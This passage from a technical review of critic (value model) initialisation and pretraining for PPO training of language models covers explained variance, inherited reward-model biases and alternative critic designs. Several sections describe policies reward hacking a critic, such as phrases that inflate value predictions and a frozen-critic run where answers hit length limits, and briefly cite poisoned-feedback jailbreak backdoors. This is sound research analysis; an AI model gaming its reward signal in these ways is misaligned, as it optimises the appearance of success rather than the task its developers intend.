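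An explained variance of −33.6 means that the variance of the critic's errors was 34.6 times that of the returns. If one attempt in five earned a reward of 1 and the rest earned 0, the returns had a variance of 0.16 and the critic's errors had a standard deviation of about 2.4. T1 uses $\lambda = 1$, so these errors did not bias the policy's updates, but they made the variance of the advantages about 35 times what it would have been if T1 had subtracted the average return instead.

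Yang and colleagues kept the critic from this first campaign, discarded its policy and used the critic in their main run. In that run, the explained variance was never negative and settled between 0.71 and 0.86. The policy was changing while this critic warmed up, whereas VC-PPO freezes it. The two curves are not a controlled comparison, because the main run had different tasks, a better starting policy and a reward for each test that a solution passed. Harder tasks have more tests, and a critic can partly estimate the number from the instructions, which makes these returns easier to predict.

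Better predictions did not always improve the policy. In trial runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, raising the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's lifted the explained variance from −39 to 0.11, but the reward stayed flat. Yang and colleagues concluded that the all-or-nothing reward was limiting the policy. On tasks that the model almost never completes, even a perfect critic predicts 0 and the return is 0, so the policy has nothing to learn from.

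Shen and colleagues, whose critics also have a new head, studied which answers to pretrain the critic on. Only 5.0% of the initial policy's answers longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% after 1,600 steps of training. A critic that has seen only the initial policy's answers learns to associate length with wrong answers, so it will underestimate long answers just as the policy starts to get more of them right. They therefore pretrained on answers pooled from policies of different strengths.

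The critic trained on the pooled data had higher explained variance early in PPO, but the other critic narrowed the gap. After 1,600 steps, the average score over seven benchmarks was 80.78 with the pooled data and 79.86 with the other set. Part of this difference may come from the amount of data, since the pooled set had 327,680 answers and the other 65,536. Pooling also has a theoretical drawback, because the critic should estimate the current policy's expected return, and answers from stronger policies bias that estimate upward. *Le Critique* (2026), which pretrained its critics for only 20 steps, also proposes using data from diverse policies to help the critic adapt as the policy changes.

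In the same project, the new head accounted for over 99% of the squared gradient norm in the first 10 critic updates, although it has just 2,048 weights in a model of 35 billion parameters. This confirms the imbalance predicted by the formulas for a linear head. Its practical importance is less clear, because the value loss at the end of pretraining was 0.20 both with a clipping threshold of 1, which clipped 99.7% of the updates, and with a threshold of 10, which clipped only 12.5%. The scale of the head's initial weights mainly affected the early loss, which was 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.01 and 0.45 with one of about 0.0005. The final losses were 0.24 and 0.21, respectively.

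| | Critic's start | Training before the main PPO run | Weight of the final reward in the first token's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues (VC-PPO) | Reward model | 100 steps, frozen policy | Practically 0 on long answers |
| *VAPO* | Reward model | 50 steps, frozen policy | Practically 0 |
| Yang and colleagues (T1) | Language model, new head | One pass over about 14,600 tasks, policy also learning | 1 |
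| Shen and colleagues (S3AC) | New head | Two passes over stored answers | About 0.5 |

Only the two ByteDance projects began from a reward model. The 2026 results support value pretraining in general, but they provide little evidence about how long a critic copied from a reward model needs to be pretrained. A copied head starts with a systematic error, while a new one starts with a random or near-zero output, so their early readings can differ considerably even if both critics end up equally good.

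### Reading explained variance

The usual measure of whether a critic is ready is

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(G_t - V(s_t)\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(G_t)}.$$

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, show why 0 is the natural threshold. Let $P_V$ be the variance of the true values across states, $P_e$ the variance of the critic's errors, and $R$ the variance that comes from the policy's random continuation. Then

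$$\text{EV} = \frac{P_V - P_e}{P_V + R}.$$

When the critic's explained variance is below 0, its errors vary more than the values it is supposed to predict, and at $\lambda = 1$ using the average return as the baseline would give the policy less noisy advantages. Pan and colleagues checked this by adding random noise to a trained critic in a small grid game. The policy did worse as they added more noise, and collapsed at the highest level. Training the critic alone for 200 steps before PPO made the policy learn faster and more steadily. So did replacing the critic's predictions with the average return for the first 25 or 50 steps, which needs no separate pretraining phase.

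The formula also shows that even a perfect critic, with $P_e = 0$, doesn't reach an explained variance of 1 unless $R$ is 0 too. Suppose the policy solves half the prompts 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, for rewards of +1 and −1. The true values at the start of an answer are 0.6 and −0.6, with a variance of 0.36, and the returns have a variance of 1, so no critic can exceed 0.36 at that point. In the runs of Shen and colleagues, explained variance late in training ranged from 0.31 to 0.67, and the 0.31 did not indicate a failed critic. It makes more sense to look for a plateau than for a particular number.

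Explained variance doesn't detect a constant error. If every prediction is 4 points too high, the variance of the errors doesn't change, yet at $\lambda$ below 1 the policy learns to avoid ending its answers. The average prediction therefore needs a separate check. Explained variance should also be computed against the observed returns, because GAE targets with $\lambda$ below 1 contain the critic's own predictions and can inflate the result.

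Both checks are more informative when computed separately at each position, counted in tokens from the start of the answer. At each position, an accurate critic's average prediction equals the average return of the answers that reach it, and the average advantage before centring is 0. This fails if one counts back from the end or in percentages of the finished answer, because both depend on the answer's final length, which is not available to the critic when it makes its prediction. Even a perfect critic may then appear biased.

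When rewards are simply right or wrong, a calibration plot provides a further test by grouping states by their predicted chance of success and comparing each group's prediction with its actual success rate. In the tool-use experiments of Kumar and colleagues, the average gap between the two was 0.238 without a warm-up, 0.137 after a warm-up on random data and 0.043 after a warm-up on a deliberately chosen mixture. The random data left the predictions too close together, a fault that could not be identified from explained variance alone.

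### A checklist for the first steps

The first four rows apply before the policy's first update, to prompts the critic has not trained on. All but the last row assume the program logs raw values, before it centres or rescales the advantages.

| What to log | Healthy | Unhealthy | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction minus average return, by tokens from the start | Close to 0 at every position | The same gap everywhere, or a gap that changes along the answer | For a uniform gap, correct the head's bias. Otherwise continue value pretraining with λ = 1 |
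| Explained variance against observed returns | Above 0 and no longer rising | 0 or below | Continue pretraining or raise the critic's learning rate. If PPO has to start, use the average return as the baseline for now |
| Value loss on training prompts and on new prompts | Both fall, then level off | Loss on new prompts rises while the other falls | Go back to an earlier checkpoint, or pretrain on more varied answers |
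| Predicted and actual success rates | Roughly equal in each group | Predictions bunched around the average | Include more clear successes and failures, especially among long answers |
| Average advantage, by tokens from the start | Close to 0 at every position | A persistent slope or offset | Check the predictions against the returns, since the slope alone does not show which way length will move |
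| Answer length and held-out score during the first PPO steps | Length steady, or changing while the score improves | Length and score fall together | Stop, reload the initial policy, and pretrain the critic for longer or set the policy's λ to 1 |
| Explained variance while the policy learns | Stays near its earlier plateau | Falls steadily | Give the critic more updates per batch or a higher learning rate |
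| Explained variance and reward together | Reward rises once the critic is good | The critic improves and the reward stays flat | Look at the difficulty of the tasks and at whether the reward recognises partial progress |

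## How the reward model's biases reach the value estimates

A critic can pass all the checks above and still undervalue one kind of answer, because those checks average over many answers. Reward models often score some features of an answer too high or too low, and a critic copied from one may start with the same bias. But a critic can also learn that bias from the rewards, so finding it in a copied critic doesn't show that the copying caused it.

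### Through the rewards and through the weights

Suppose the reward model's score for a finished answer is $r_\phi(x,y) = q(x,y) + b(x,y)$, where $q$ is the score a careful reader would give and $b$ is the bias. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the value of an unfinished answer is

$$V^{\pi}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[q(x,y)\mid s_t\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[b(x,y)\mid s_t\big].$$

A perfect critic predicts the reward model's biases along with the rest of the reward. If the reward model overrates long answers by half a point, the critic should add half a point wherever the policy is certain to write a long answer, and a quarter of a point where the chance is 50%. A critic that starts from the SFT model will learn to do the same, because the bias is in the rewards it trains on. Correcting the bias in the critic would make its predictions of those rewards worse.

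The bias can also enter the critic through the copied weights, before the critic has been trained on any rewards. When the same reward model supplies the rewards, this may even help, since $b$ is part of what the critic has to predict. If a checker supplies them instead, the returns don't contain $b$, so any of it that the critic retains from the copied weights is an error.

Runs with verifiable rewards therefore isolate the effect of the weights. The collapse that Yuan and colleagues traced to the critic occurred in this setting, but the bias involved was related to position in the answer. The only evidence on content-related biases is the overall result of *Tulu 3*, where a critic copied from a general reward model did better than the alternative despite any preferences it inherited.

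The isolation is incomplete because a reward model and an SFT model are usually fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, so both can have biases that come from pretraining.

### What a reward model inherits from its base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured such a bias. They asked questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. They compared the rankings of words that psychologists had sorted into agency (such as "success" and "skills") and communion (such as "love" and "friends"). The study covered ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. It used 54 versions of the questions, half of which asked for the worst thing instead of the best.

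For the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed for the negative questions. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If two normal distributions differ by that much, a random draw from the higher one exceeds a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time. The ten top-scoring tokens included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models.

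The developers of these ten models used different data and methods, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using identical comparisons and settings. The gap between the two reward models was widest early on, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stayed about the same. With a larger dataset, roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of the gap. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both others after 100,000 comparisons. The same leanings also appeared in the next-token probabilities of the underlying language models, including the versions without instruction tuning.

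Initialising the critic from the SFT model instead of the reward model doesn't avoid a bias that comes from pretraining, because both start from the same pretrained model. The SFT model may even have more of the bias, since preference training reduced it in the reward model. However, the reward model's head already turns the bias into a score, whereas a new value head has no systematic preference until it is trained.

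The study's results are also hard to convert into errors in value, because they concern the ranks of words, mostly in one-word answers, and a difference in rank could mean a large or a tiny difference in score. Christian and colleagues did not measure biases towards length, style or agreement with the user, which probably matter more in practice for PPO.

*VRPO* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence about length. When dialogue models were trained with a learned reward model, their answers became much longer under both PPO and GRPO, while dialogue quality collapsed. GRPO has no critic, so a bias in the critic cannot explain the longer answers under GRPO. The reward is a more likely cause, although GRPO's way of averaging over tokens can also affect length.

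### A reward model that scores hedging too low

In a hypothetical example, human labellers preferred confident answers, so the reward model learnt to score an answer lower if it contains a hedge such as "probably". Partway through a problem, the policy writes a hedge half the time. After a hedge, it tends to check its work and gets the answer right 60% of the time, compared with 50% without one. A checker scores correct answers 1 and all others 0.

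The value before the choice is 0.55, so the hedge has a true advantage of 0.05 and the plain wording one of −0.05. Now suppose the critic has inherited the reward model's tendency and predicts 0.2 too little in every state after a hedge, but is correct everywhere else. If 40 more tokens follow, the error formula from the discussion of unfinished text gives, for the hedge,

$$\Delta\hat A = -0.2\,(1-\lambda^{40}),$$

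which is −0.17 at $\lambda = 0.95$ and 0 at $\lambda = 1$. The average advantages are then as follows.

| Source of the reward | Critic's predictions | Hedge, λ = 0.95 | Plain wording, λ = 0.95 | Hedge, λ = 1 | Plain wording, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | Correct | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Checker | 0.2 too low after a hedge | −0.12 | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Reward model that subtracts 0.2 for a hedge | Correct | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 |

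With the inherited error and $\lambda = 0.95$, PPO makes the hedge less likely, even though the hedge helps the policy solve problems and the checker does not penalise it. Even an error of 0.12 would reverse the order. At $\lambda = 1$, the hedge keeps its correct average advantage. The advantage of each token after it is 0.2 too high, which only adds noise. Just after the hedge, the mean squared advantage rises from 0.24 to 0.28.

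In the last row, the critic makes no error. The reward itself is lower after a hedge, so PPO discourages hedging at both values of $\lambda$. Value pretraining or a different starting point for the critic would not change this, and the only remedy is to correct or replace the reward model.

The example assumes that the copied critic lowers its predictions as soon as the hedge appears. A real critic might not, because a reward model's outputs on unfinished text reflect quality poorly and may reflect a learnt bias just as poorly. The critic's initial bias therefore has to be measured on unfinished answers rather than inferred from the reward model's scores on finished ones.

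### What calibration removes

Value pretraining penalises inherited errors like any others, because it trains the critic to predict the observed returns. How well it corrects an error tied to a particular feature of the text depends on how often the frozen policy writes that feature. A hedge found in 5% of 25,600 answers gives 1,280 examples, which is ample evidence that the critic's predictions after the hedge are too low. A feature found in one answer per thousand gives only about 26. If PPO later makes that feature common, the policy will start to learn from predictions that value pretraining barely corrected.

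The usual measurements would not reveal the problem. If 5% of all states come after a hedge and the predictions there are 0.2 too low, the error adds only $0.05 \times 0.2^2 = 0.002$ to the value loss. With returns that are 0 or 1 equally often, it lowers explained variance by less than 0.01. Averaging the difference between prediction and return over only the answers with a hedge is far more sensitive. With 100 such answers, the average has a standard error of about 0.05, so an error of 0.2 is easy to see.

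Even when the critic's predictions are correct, the copied backbone may still represent the features behind the bias. The head can learn to give those features no weight, but they may regain influence on text unlike the pretraining data. This concern is plausible, but there is little evidence either way. Zheng and colleagues found that PPO converged to similar results from both starts, but their comparison was too coarse to detect a lasting bias against one kind of wording. Christian and colleagues found that reward models can keep part of an inherited leaning through further training. However, they trained on comparisons, which contain no information about a feature that both answers share, so regression on returns is a stricter test of whether a leaning survives.

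The critic can also share the reward model's blind spots. If the reward model cannot distinguish a fluent false claim from a true one, its scores don't depend on the difference, and a critic can predict them perfectly without detecting the difference either. High explained variance then shows that the critic predicts the reward model well, but it is not evidence that the rewards are right. With verifiable rewards, this blind spot makes the critic less accurate, so training pushes it to learn the distinction.

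### When a biased critic leaves the objective unchanged

*Bringing Value Models Back* takes a more reassuring view, contrasting critics with process reward models, which give a reward for each step of an answer. A process reward becomes part of what the policy maximises, so the policy can exploit its mistakes. Value estimates, by contrast, act as a baseline and leave the objective unchanged in expectation. According to the paper, this makes value modelling resistant to reward hacking and robust to imperfect critics.

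This is true at $\lambda = 1$ however biased the critic is, as the error formula showed. When $\lambda < 1$, it generally fails unless the critic's later predictions are accurate.

Schulman and colleagues also describe the critic's role as reward shaping, and this shows how a policy could exploit a critic. Each temporal-difference error can be read as the token's own reward plus a bonus for any rise in the prediction and a deduction for any fall. Suppose an authoritative phrase raises the prediction by 0.3, the prediction drops back 20 tokens later, and the return is unaffected. At $\lambda = 1$ the rise and fall cancel in the phrase's advantage. At $\lambda = 0.95$ the later fall has less weight, which leaves

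$$0.3 - 0.95^{20}\times 0.3 \approx 0.19.$$

The policy gains from writing phrases that temporarily raise the critic's prediction, so it can hack the critic much as it can hack a process reward model.

The baseline argument also assumes that the critic influences the policy only through the advantages. If the two share a backbone, the value loss changes the policy's weights directly, at any $\lambda$. The argument holds only in expectation, meaning on average over unlimited samples, whereas a real run learns from noisy batches and may stop before the noise averages out. Even when all these conditions hold, training still optimises the objective that the rewards define, including their biases.

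So the argument is strong for a separate critic with $\lambda = 1$ and much weaker for methods that depend on later predictions, as *VAPO* does on long answers.

### A critic used as the reward

Replacing the reward entirely with a critic's predictions shows most clearly how far a policy can exploit the critic. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Unlocking the Critic* with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. They first trained a critic during 800 steps of ordinary PPO, on about 560,000 answers marked by a checker. They then froze the critic and continued training the policy without the checker, using the critic's prediction at the last token as the reward and its predictions at earlier tokens as the baseline.

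The critic was good by the usual standards, scoring a correct answer above an incorrect one 96% of the time when both came from the policy at the same stage of training. But its scores tended to fall as answers got longer. Among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, the correlation between score and length was −0.43. Li and colleagues estimated this trend and subtracted it from the reward, with a different strength in each of four runs. They measured strength by comparing the variation in the correction with the typical score gap between correct and incorrect answers. All four runs started from the same policy, which solved AIME 2026 problems on 21.2% of attempts.

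| Strength of the length correction | Change in answer length | Best AIME 2026 score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −35% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | −4% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | +13% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | +34% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

The run with the strongest correction first rose from 21.2% to 29.2%, passing the 25.0% best score of PPO with the checker, and then fell below its starting point. The exam has only 30 problems, so the rise amounts to fewer than two and a half problems. The decline is more convincing because the policy's behaviour changed so much at the same time. By the end, 97% of its training answers reached the length limit, and an average answer stated its result 68 times, up from about twice at the start.

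The corrected score was still unsafe to maximise. The correction removed the average trend, but scores still fell with length among correct answers and rose with length among incorrect ones. Converting the corrected score to a yes-or-no reward worked. The reward was 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, so raising the score further above the threshold brought no extra reward. Answer lengths then stayed within 13% of their initial level, and one of these runs averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks, against 41.8% for PPO with the checker.

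Li and colleagues call the remaining dependence on length a bias. It clearly was one in a reward, where it can do harm, but it may not have been an error in a prediction. The average score was 0.88 for the shortest tenth of answers and 0.13 for those at the length limit, close to the actual success rates of 0.92 and 0.14. If long answers are more often wrong, a critic that cannot reliably tell correct answers from wrong ones should use length as evidence. It will then give long answers lower scores, even among those that turn out to be correct.

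This critic started from the SFT model with a new head and learned only from a checker, so it cannot have inherited its dependence on length from a reward model. If a critic copied from a reward model shows a similar pattern, that pattern could also come from something other than the reward model.

The experiment is an extreme case, but ordinary PPO with a low $\lambda$ partly resembles it on long answers. An ordinary critic, however, keeps learning. When the policy finds a phrase that raises the critic's predictions without raising returns, training on later batches lowers the predictions after that phrase. A frozen critic never makes this correction, so ordinary PPO is probably less prone to collapse than these runs suggest.

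### Indirect evidence from noisy and poisoned rewards

A limited literature search found no experiment that directly tests whether a bias passes from a reward model to the policy through the critic's initial weights. Such a test would initialise one critic from a biased reward model and another from an unbiased one, train a policy with each critic using the same unbiased reward, and compare what the policies learn.

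The closest work varies the rewards instead. Zhu and colleagues changed how the critic learns from a noisy reward model. An information bottleneck limits how much detail the critic's internal representation can retain about the text, and extra losses based on next-token prediction keep the critic sensitive to the meaning of important words. In the dialogue task, answer length hardly changed, and the policy trained with this critic ended at an average score of 83.8%, compared with 40.1% for ordinary PPO and 36.2% for GRPO.

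Zhu and colleagues conclude that the critic can correct errors in the rewards. This is plausible for random errors at any $\lambda$, because better predictions reduce noise. At $\lambda = 1$, however, the critic can't correct the effect of a systematic bias, such as a preference for long answers, on the average gradient, because it acts only as a baseline. Below 1, a critic that has not learnt the bias can weaken it, since its predictions at later tokens replace part of the biased reward. A low $\lambda$ can therefore reduce bias as well as introduce it. All the methods compared used the same initialisation, so the results don't show whether the critic's initialisation matters.

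Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, found it easy to corrupt a reward model through its training data, but transferring the corruption to the policy through PPO took far more altered data. A bias in the reward model therefore doesn't automatically become a bias in the policy. They compared amounts of altered data but not ways of initialising the critic, so their results don't show whether copying the reward model's weights into the critic contributed to the transfer.

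### An audit with paired prefixes

Without published tests, a team that suspects a particular bias has to measure it itself. It can do this before PPO starts, using the answers collected for value pretraining.

1. Freeze the policy, collect answers and their rewards, and train two critics on them in the same order with $\lambda = 1$. One starts from the reward model and the other from the SFT model with a new head. Save both before training and at several points during it. A third critic, with the reward model's backbone and a new head, helps to separate the effects of backbone and head.
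2. Take a few hundred unfinished answers to new prompts and make two versions of each that differ only in the suspect feature, for instance "The answer is" and "The answer is probably". Discard pairs in which the policy would almost never write one of the versions, because PPO will seldom ask for a value there.
3. Compute each critic's prediction for the version with the feature minus its prediction for the version without it.
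4. Let the frozen policy finish both versions several times, and compare the difference in average reward with the difference in predictions.

The last step is necessary because the feature may really change the value, as the hedge did in the example. For pair $i$, let $d_i^{\text{RM}}$ and $d_i^{\text{SFT}}$ be the two critics' differences in prediction and $g_i$ the true difference in value. The gap between their errors is

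$$\big(d_i^{\text{RM}} - g_i\big) - \big(d_i^{\text{SFT}} - g_i\big) = d_i^{\text{RM}} - d_i^{\text{SFT}}.$$

The true difference cancels when the two critics are compared, so checking whether the two initialisations disagree takes only a forward pass through each critic and no extra answers. The continuations are needed to determine which critic is right, or whether both are wrong. With 200 pairs and 16 continuations of each version (6,400 in all), the estimate of the average true difference has a standard error of at most 0.0125 for rewards of 0 and 1, which is precise enough to detect a bias of 0.05.

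Comparing one critic from each initialisation gives little evidence. *Bringing Value Models Back* reports that an ordinary critic picked the better of two possible next segments only 60.4% of the time. It also reports that final errors varied sharply across ten random seeds for critics of each size, so each initialisation needs several seeds.

One way to check that the audit can detect an inherited bias is to train an extra reward model on comparisons altered so that answers with a harmless marker, such as a particular opening word, always win. If a critic copied from this model doesn't give higher values to answers with the marker, even before value pretraining, either the audit's pairs are unsuitable or the bias doesn't appear in unfinished text.

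| Result | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The reward-model start has an error at first, but not after value pretraining | The copied outputs | Keep the start and finish value pretraining before PPO |
| The error remains with the reward-model start and is absent with the SFT start | The copied weights | Pretrain on more answers with the feature, or use the SFT start. Until the error is gone, set the policy's λ to 1 |
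| Both starts have the same error | The shared base model, or too few examples of the feature | Collect more varied answers, since changing the start won't help |
| Both critics match the returns, but an independent judge disagrees with the rewards | The reward model's scores | Correct or replace the reward model |

The audit covers only answers that the initial policy can write. During PPO, counting how often the feature appears in each batch shows whether the policy is moving towards or away from it. If the count changes quickly, repeating the comparison with the current policy and critic shows whether the critic is still accurate on the new answers.

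## Other ways to obtain a critic, or to do without one

A team that rewards its policy with a checker may have no reward model to copy, and a team whose audit found a persistent bias in its reward model may not want to copy it. Either team can initialise the critic from the policy, or drop the critic and compare several answers to the same prompt. Less commonly, a team can train a value model directly on preference data, or have a language model reason about an unfinished answer before estimating its value.

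### A copy of the policy with a new head

The simplest procedure is to copy the policy, replace its next-token layer with a new value head, and briefly pretrain the copy to predict values. This takes as much memory as a copied reward model. The critic's tokeniser always matches the policy's, and the critic inherits nothing from preference comparisons beyond what the policy already has.

In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison of Mistral AI initialised the critic this way with 4-billion-parameter Qwen models and only 20 critic updates before PPO-style training. They kept the warm-up short so that runs with and without a critic would use about the same number of sampled answers. Their main idea is to give the critic information that the policy is not given. To judge a half-filled sudoku, an ordinary critic has to work out whether the grid can still be completed, which is nearly as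 hard as solving it, whereas a critic given the solved grid only has to compare the two.

At $\lambda = 1$, giving the critic extra information doesn't bias the policy's gradient, provided that the information does not depend on the token whose advantage is being estimated. The critic can therefore be given a reference solution, or other answers to the same prompt and their rewards, but not the later tokens of the same answer or that answer's reward.

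| Task | Extra information for the critic | Ordinary critic against the group average | Critic with extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym (short puzzles), 8 answers per prompt | Correct answer | Better | Best, by a small margin |
| CodeIO (predicting a program's input or output), 4 answers | The other three answers and their rewards | Slightly worse | Best |
| Sudoku, 4 answers | Solved grid | Worse | Best, with the largest gain over the ordinary critic |

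These results are average training rewards over two or three seeds, not scores on new problems. The runs with a critic used two extra machines with eight H200 GPUs each, which doubled the hardware for Reasoning Gym. So a well-informed critic can lead to higher training reward from the same number of answers, but it is unclear whether it would still do so if the runs with and without a critic used the same number of GPUs.

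The ordinary critic may have done poorly on sudoku because its warm-up was short. The kind of predictions it makes were useful there by the end of training, but Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that bad advantage estimates early on had slowed the policy, which never caught up. Twenty warm-up updates are probably too few for long tasks.

*Start Classifying* (2026) changes the critic's head instead of its input. The critic again starts from the policy's pretrained backbone, with 30 warm-up steps. Its head divides the range from −0.1 to 1.1 into 101 bins and gives each bin a probability $p_i$. With $z_i$ for the centre of bin $i$, the predicted value is

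$$V(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{101} p_i(s)\, z_i .$$

The training target is a narrow bell curve, two or three bins wide, around the observed return, and the loss is cross-entropy instead of squared error. PPO receives only the average $V(s)$, so the policy update stays the same. The larger head barely increases memory use or training time.

The comparison below includes DAPO, a critic-free relative of GRPO. All scores are average percentages of correct answers.

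| Task and model | DAPO | PPO with an ordinary head | PPO with 101 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five sets of contest problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16.00 | 15.88 | 18.74 |
| The same problems, Qwen3-4B-Base | – | 15.33 | 17.18 |
| Contest problems with a code tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 33.35 | 37.45 | 39.15 |
| Seven sets of search questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.60 | 44.91 | 47.13 |

The gain over the ordinary head appears in all four settings, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. Its size is less certain, because the widths of the bell curve were compared on the same benchmarks as the main result, and making the curve a third wider lowered the score on the first task from 18.74 to 17.00. The ordinary head did no better than DAPO on contest problems without tools, so using a copy of the policy as the critic is not always worth the memory it takes.

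Such a head limits how wrong the critic can be at the start. If an untrained head gives all bins about the same probability, it predicts about 0.5, and no later prediction can leave the range of the bins. This rules out enormous early errors like those of the critic in T1. *Le Critique* gets a similar bound by having the critic predict the probability of success. Both designs suit checkers, whose rewards have a known range. With a learned reward, the team would first have to clip the scores. The team could still copy a reward model's backbone into such a critic, but not the reward model's head, which has only one output.

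### A value model trained directly on preference data

A team with human comparisons but no reward model could also skip training one. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) proposes decoupled value policy optimization (DVPO). This method trains a "global value model" on the data that would normally train a reward model, freezes it, and uses only this model to guide the policy.

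The value model starts from the SFT model. Each finished answer in the data has a score, which can be a rating or simply +1 for the preferred answer and −1 for the rejected one. Since there are no other rewards, that score is the return at every token. Training minimises the squared temporal-difference error

$$\big(r_t + Q_\psi(\tau, s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) - Q_\psi(\tau, s_t, a_t)\big)^2 ,$$

where $Q_\psi(\tau, s_t, a_t)$ is the expected return after token $a_t$. At the last token the target is the score itself, and at earlier tokens it is the model's own prediction one token later. The input $\tau$ is a sample of the policy's answers to other questions, from which the model is supposed to infer how capable the policy is. During PPO, the prediction for each token serves directly as its advantage. There is no reward model, and the value model receives no updates.

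Huang, Wang and colleagues justify this by arguing that a critic trained on a fixed reward model's scores learns only what was already in the preference data. This is right about human judgements, but an ordinary critic also learns how the current policy tends to finish its answers. Comparisons between other models' answers contain no information about that.

Their formal result doesn't close this gap. It assumes that the pretrained value model and a critic derived from the reward model are both within $\epsilon_Q$ of the current policy's true values, and concludes that they lead to nearly the same policy gradient. Two estimates each within $\epsilon_Q$ of the same number can differ by at most $2\epsilon_Q$, so the assumption already contains most of the conclusion. It remains unknown whether a frozen model stays that accurate as the policy changes. The result also assumes that the preference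 data cover the kinds of answers the policy will write and that no new feedback arrives. The DVPO team acknowledges that fixed guidance may fail if conditions change a lot.

With a frozen value model, the policy can also exploit the model's errors, because the value model is the policy's whole objective apart from the KL penalty. An ordinary critic at $\lambda = 1$ is only a baseline. The policy did exploit such errors in the experiment with a frozen critic as the reward.

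The benchmark results are nevertheless good. Each cell gives the scores on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, two tests in which a language model judges the answers.

| Policy at the start | PPO | GRPO | DVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned by the team | 13.5 / 11.5 | 13.4 / 10.9 | 15.1 / 12.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned by the team | 11.7 / 11.1 | 10.4 / 10.3 | 11.8 / 11.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 19.4 / 19.6 | 21.8 / 27.2 | 24.7 / 27.4 |
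| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 36.3 / 35.0 | 34.1 / 35.2 | 39.2 / 42.6 |

The lead over PPO is negligible in the second row and large in the last two. The scores have no error ranges, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation is luck. For the two instruction-tuned models, an existing reward model scored the value model's training data, so those rows don't show what happens without any reward model. A separate test suggests that using the reward model makes little difference. Value models picked the better answer 64.5% of the time when trained on reward-model scores and 67.9% of the time when trained on plain +1 and −1 labels.

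Compared with PPO, DVPO reduced memory per GPU from 41.4 to 27.5 GB (34%) for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 79.0 to 60.5 GB (23%) for the 8-billion-parameter one, although the paper's text gives the saving as 30–40%. The time per step fell by 43% and 32%, respectively. Compared with GRPO, DVPO saved little memory (6% for the larger model), but each step was 17% faster because GRPO generated five answers per prompt.

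DVPO is worth considering when answers are short, memory is limited and training stays close to the initial policy. An independent judge should check the answers during training, because the value model's predictions would keep rising even if the policy were exploiting them.

### A critic that reasons before it gives a value

An ordinary critic produces its prediction in one pass through the network. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues argue that this may not be enough computation. They cite theoretical work showing that, if a widely held assumption in complexity theory is true, some decision problems have values that a transformer of fixed depth cannot compute. That work does not show that predicting the value of an unfinished mathematics answer is one of these problems.

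Their experiment is more persuasive. They trained ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of the same frozen policy, and the larger ones were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones. Critics that wrote out their reasoning before predicting had lower errors at every size and improved with size.

The method, generative actor-critic (GenAC), works as follows.

1. The program splits each answer into segments of at least 64 tokens, about 120 on average.
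2. At the segment boundaries, the critic reads the problem and the solution so far, together with the policy's size and its recent average reward. It writes a short assessment and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10, which the program divides by ten.
3. Before PPO, the critic first imitates assessments written by GPT-5, mainly to learn the format and a reasonable length. It then practises on the frozen policy's answers, with a reward of $1-(r-\hat v)^2$ for predicting $\hat v$ when the outcome is $r$.
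4. During PPO, the policy and the critic take turns learning.

The reward in the third step encourages honest probabilities. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the critic's expected reward is

$$1 - p(1-p) - (\hat v - p)^2,$$

which is highest when $\hat v = p$.

Knowledge of the policy mattered more than general ability. GPT-5, prompted directly, had a mean squared error of 0.129 with information about the policy and 0.164 without it. A trained 8-billion-parameter critic reached 0.051. A strong model can assess whether a solution is on track, but it can't reliably predict how often this particular policy will go wrong from there.

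With an 8-billion-parameter policy, GenAC averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.4% for VC-PPO, 50.2% for GRPO and 49.9% for a leave-one-out baseline. Two further runs of VC-PPO scored 51.2% and 50.9%, so GenAC's lead over the best VC-PPO run is only 0.7 points, and GenAC was run only once. More accurate values seem to help, but there is little evidence that they help this policy much.

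The method also takes much more computation. Shan and colleagues estimate that an iteration takes 2.1 times as much as ordinary PPO, and the complete run, including pretraining, 4.5 times as much as GRPO. They did not compare the methods using equal computation. Checking each answer at only five points would reduce an iteration to about 1.2 times the computation of PPO, but whether the gain would remain is unknown. For now, a reasoning critic mainly suits a team with computation to spare whose policy has stopped improving with less demanding methods.

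### No critic, several answers per prompt

GRPO and leave-one-out methods estimate the baseline by sampling. The policy writes $K$ answers to the same prompt, which get rewards $R_1,\dots,R_K$ with mean $\bar R$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$. The advantages of answer $i$ are

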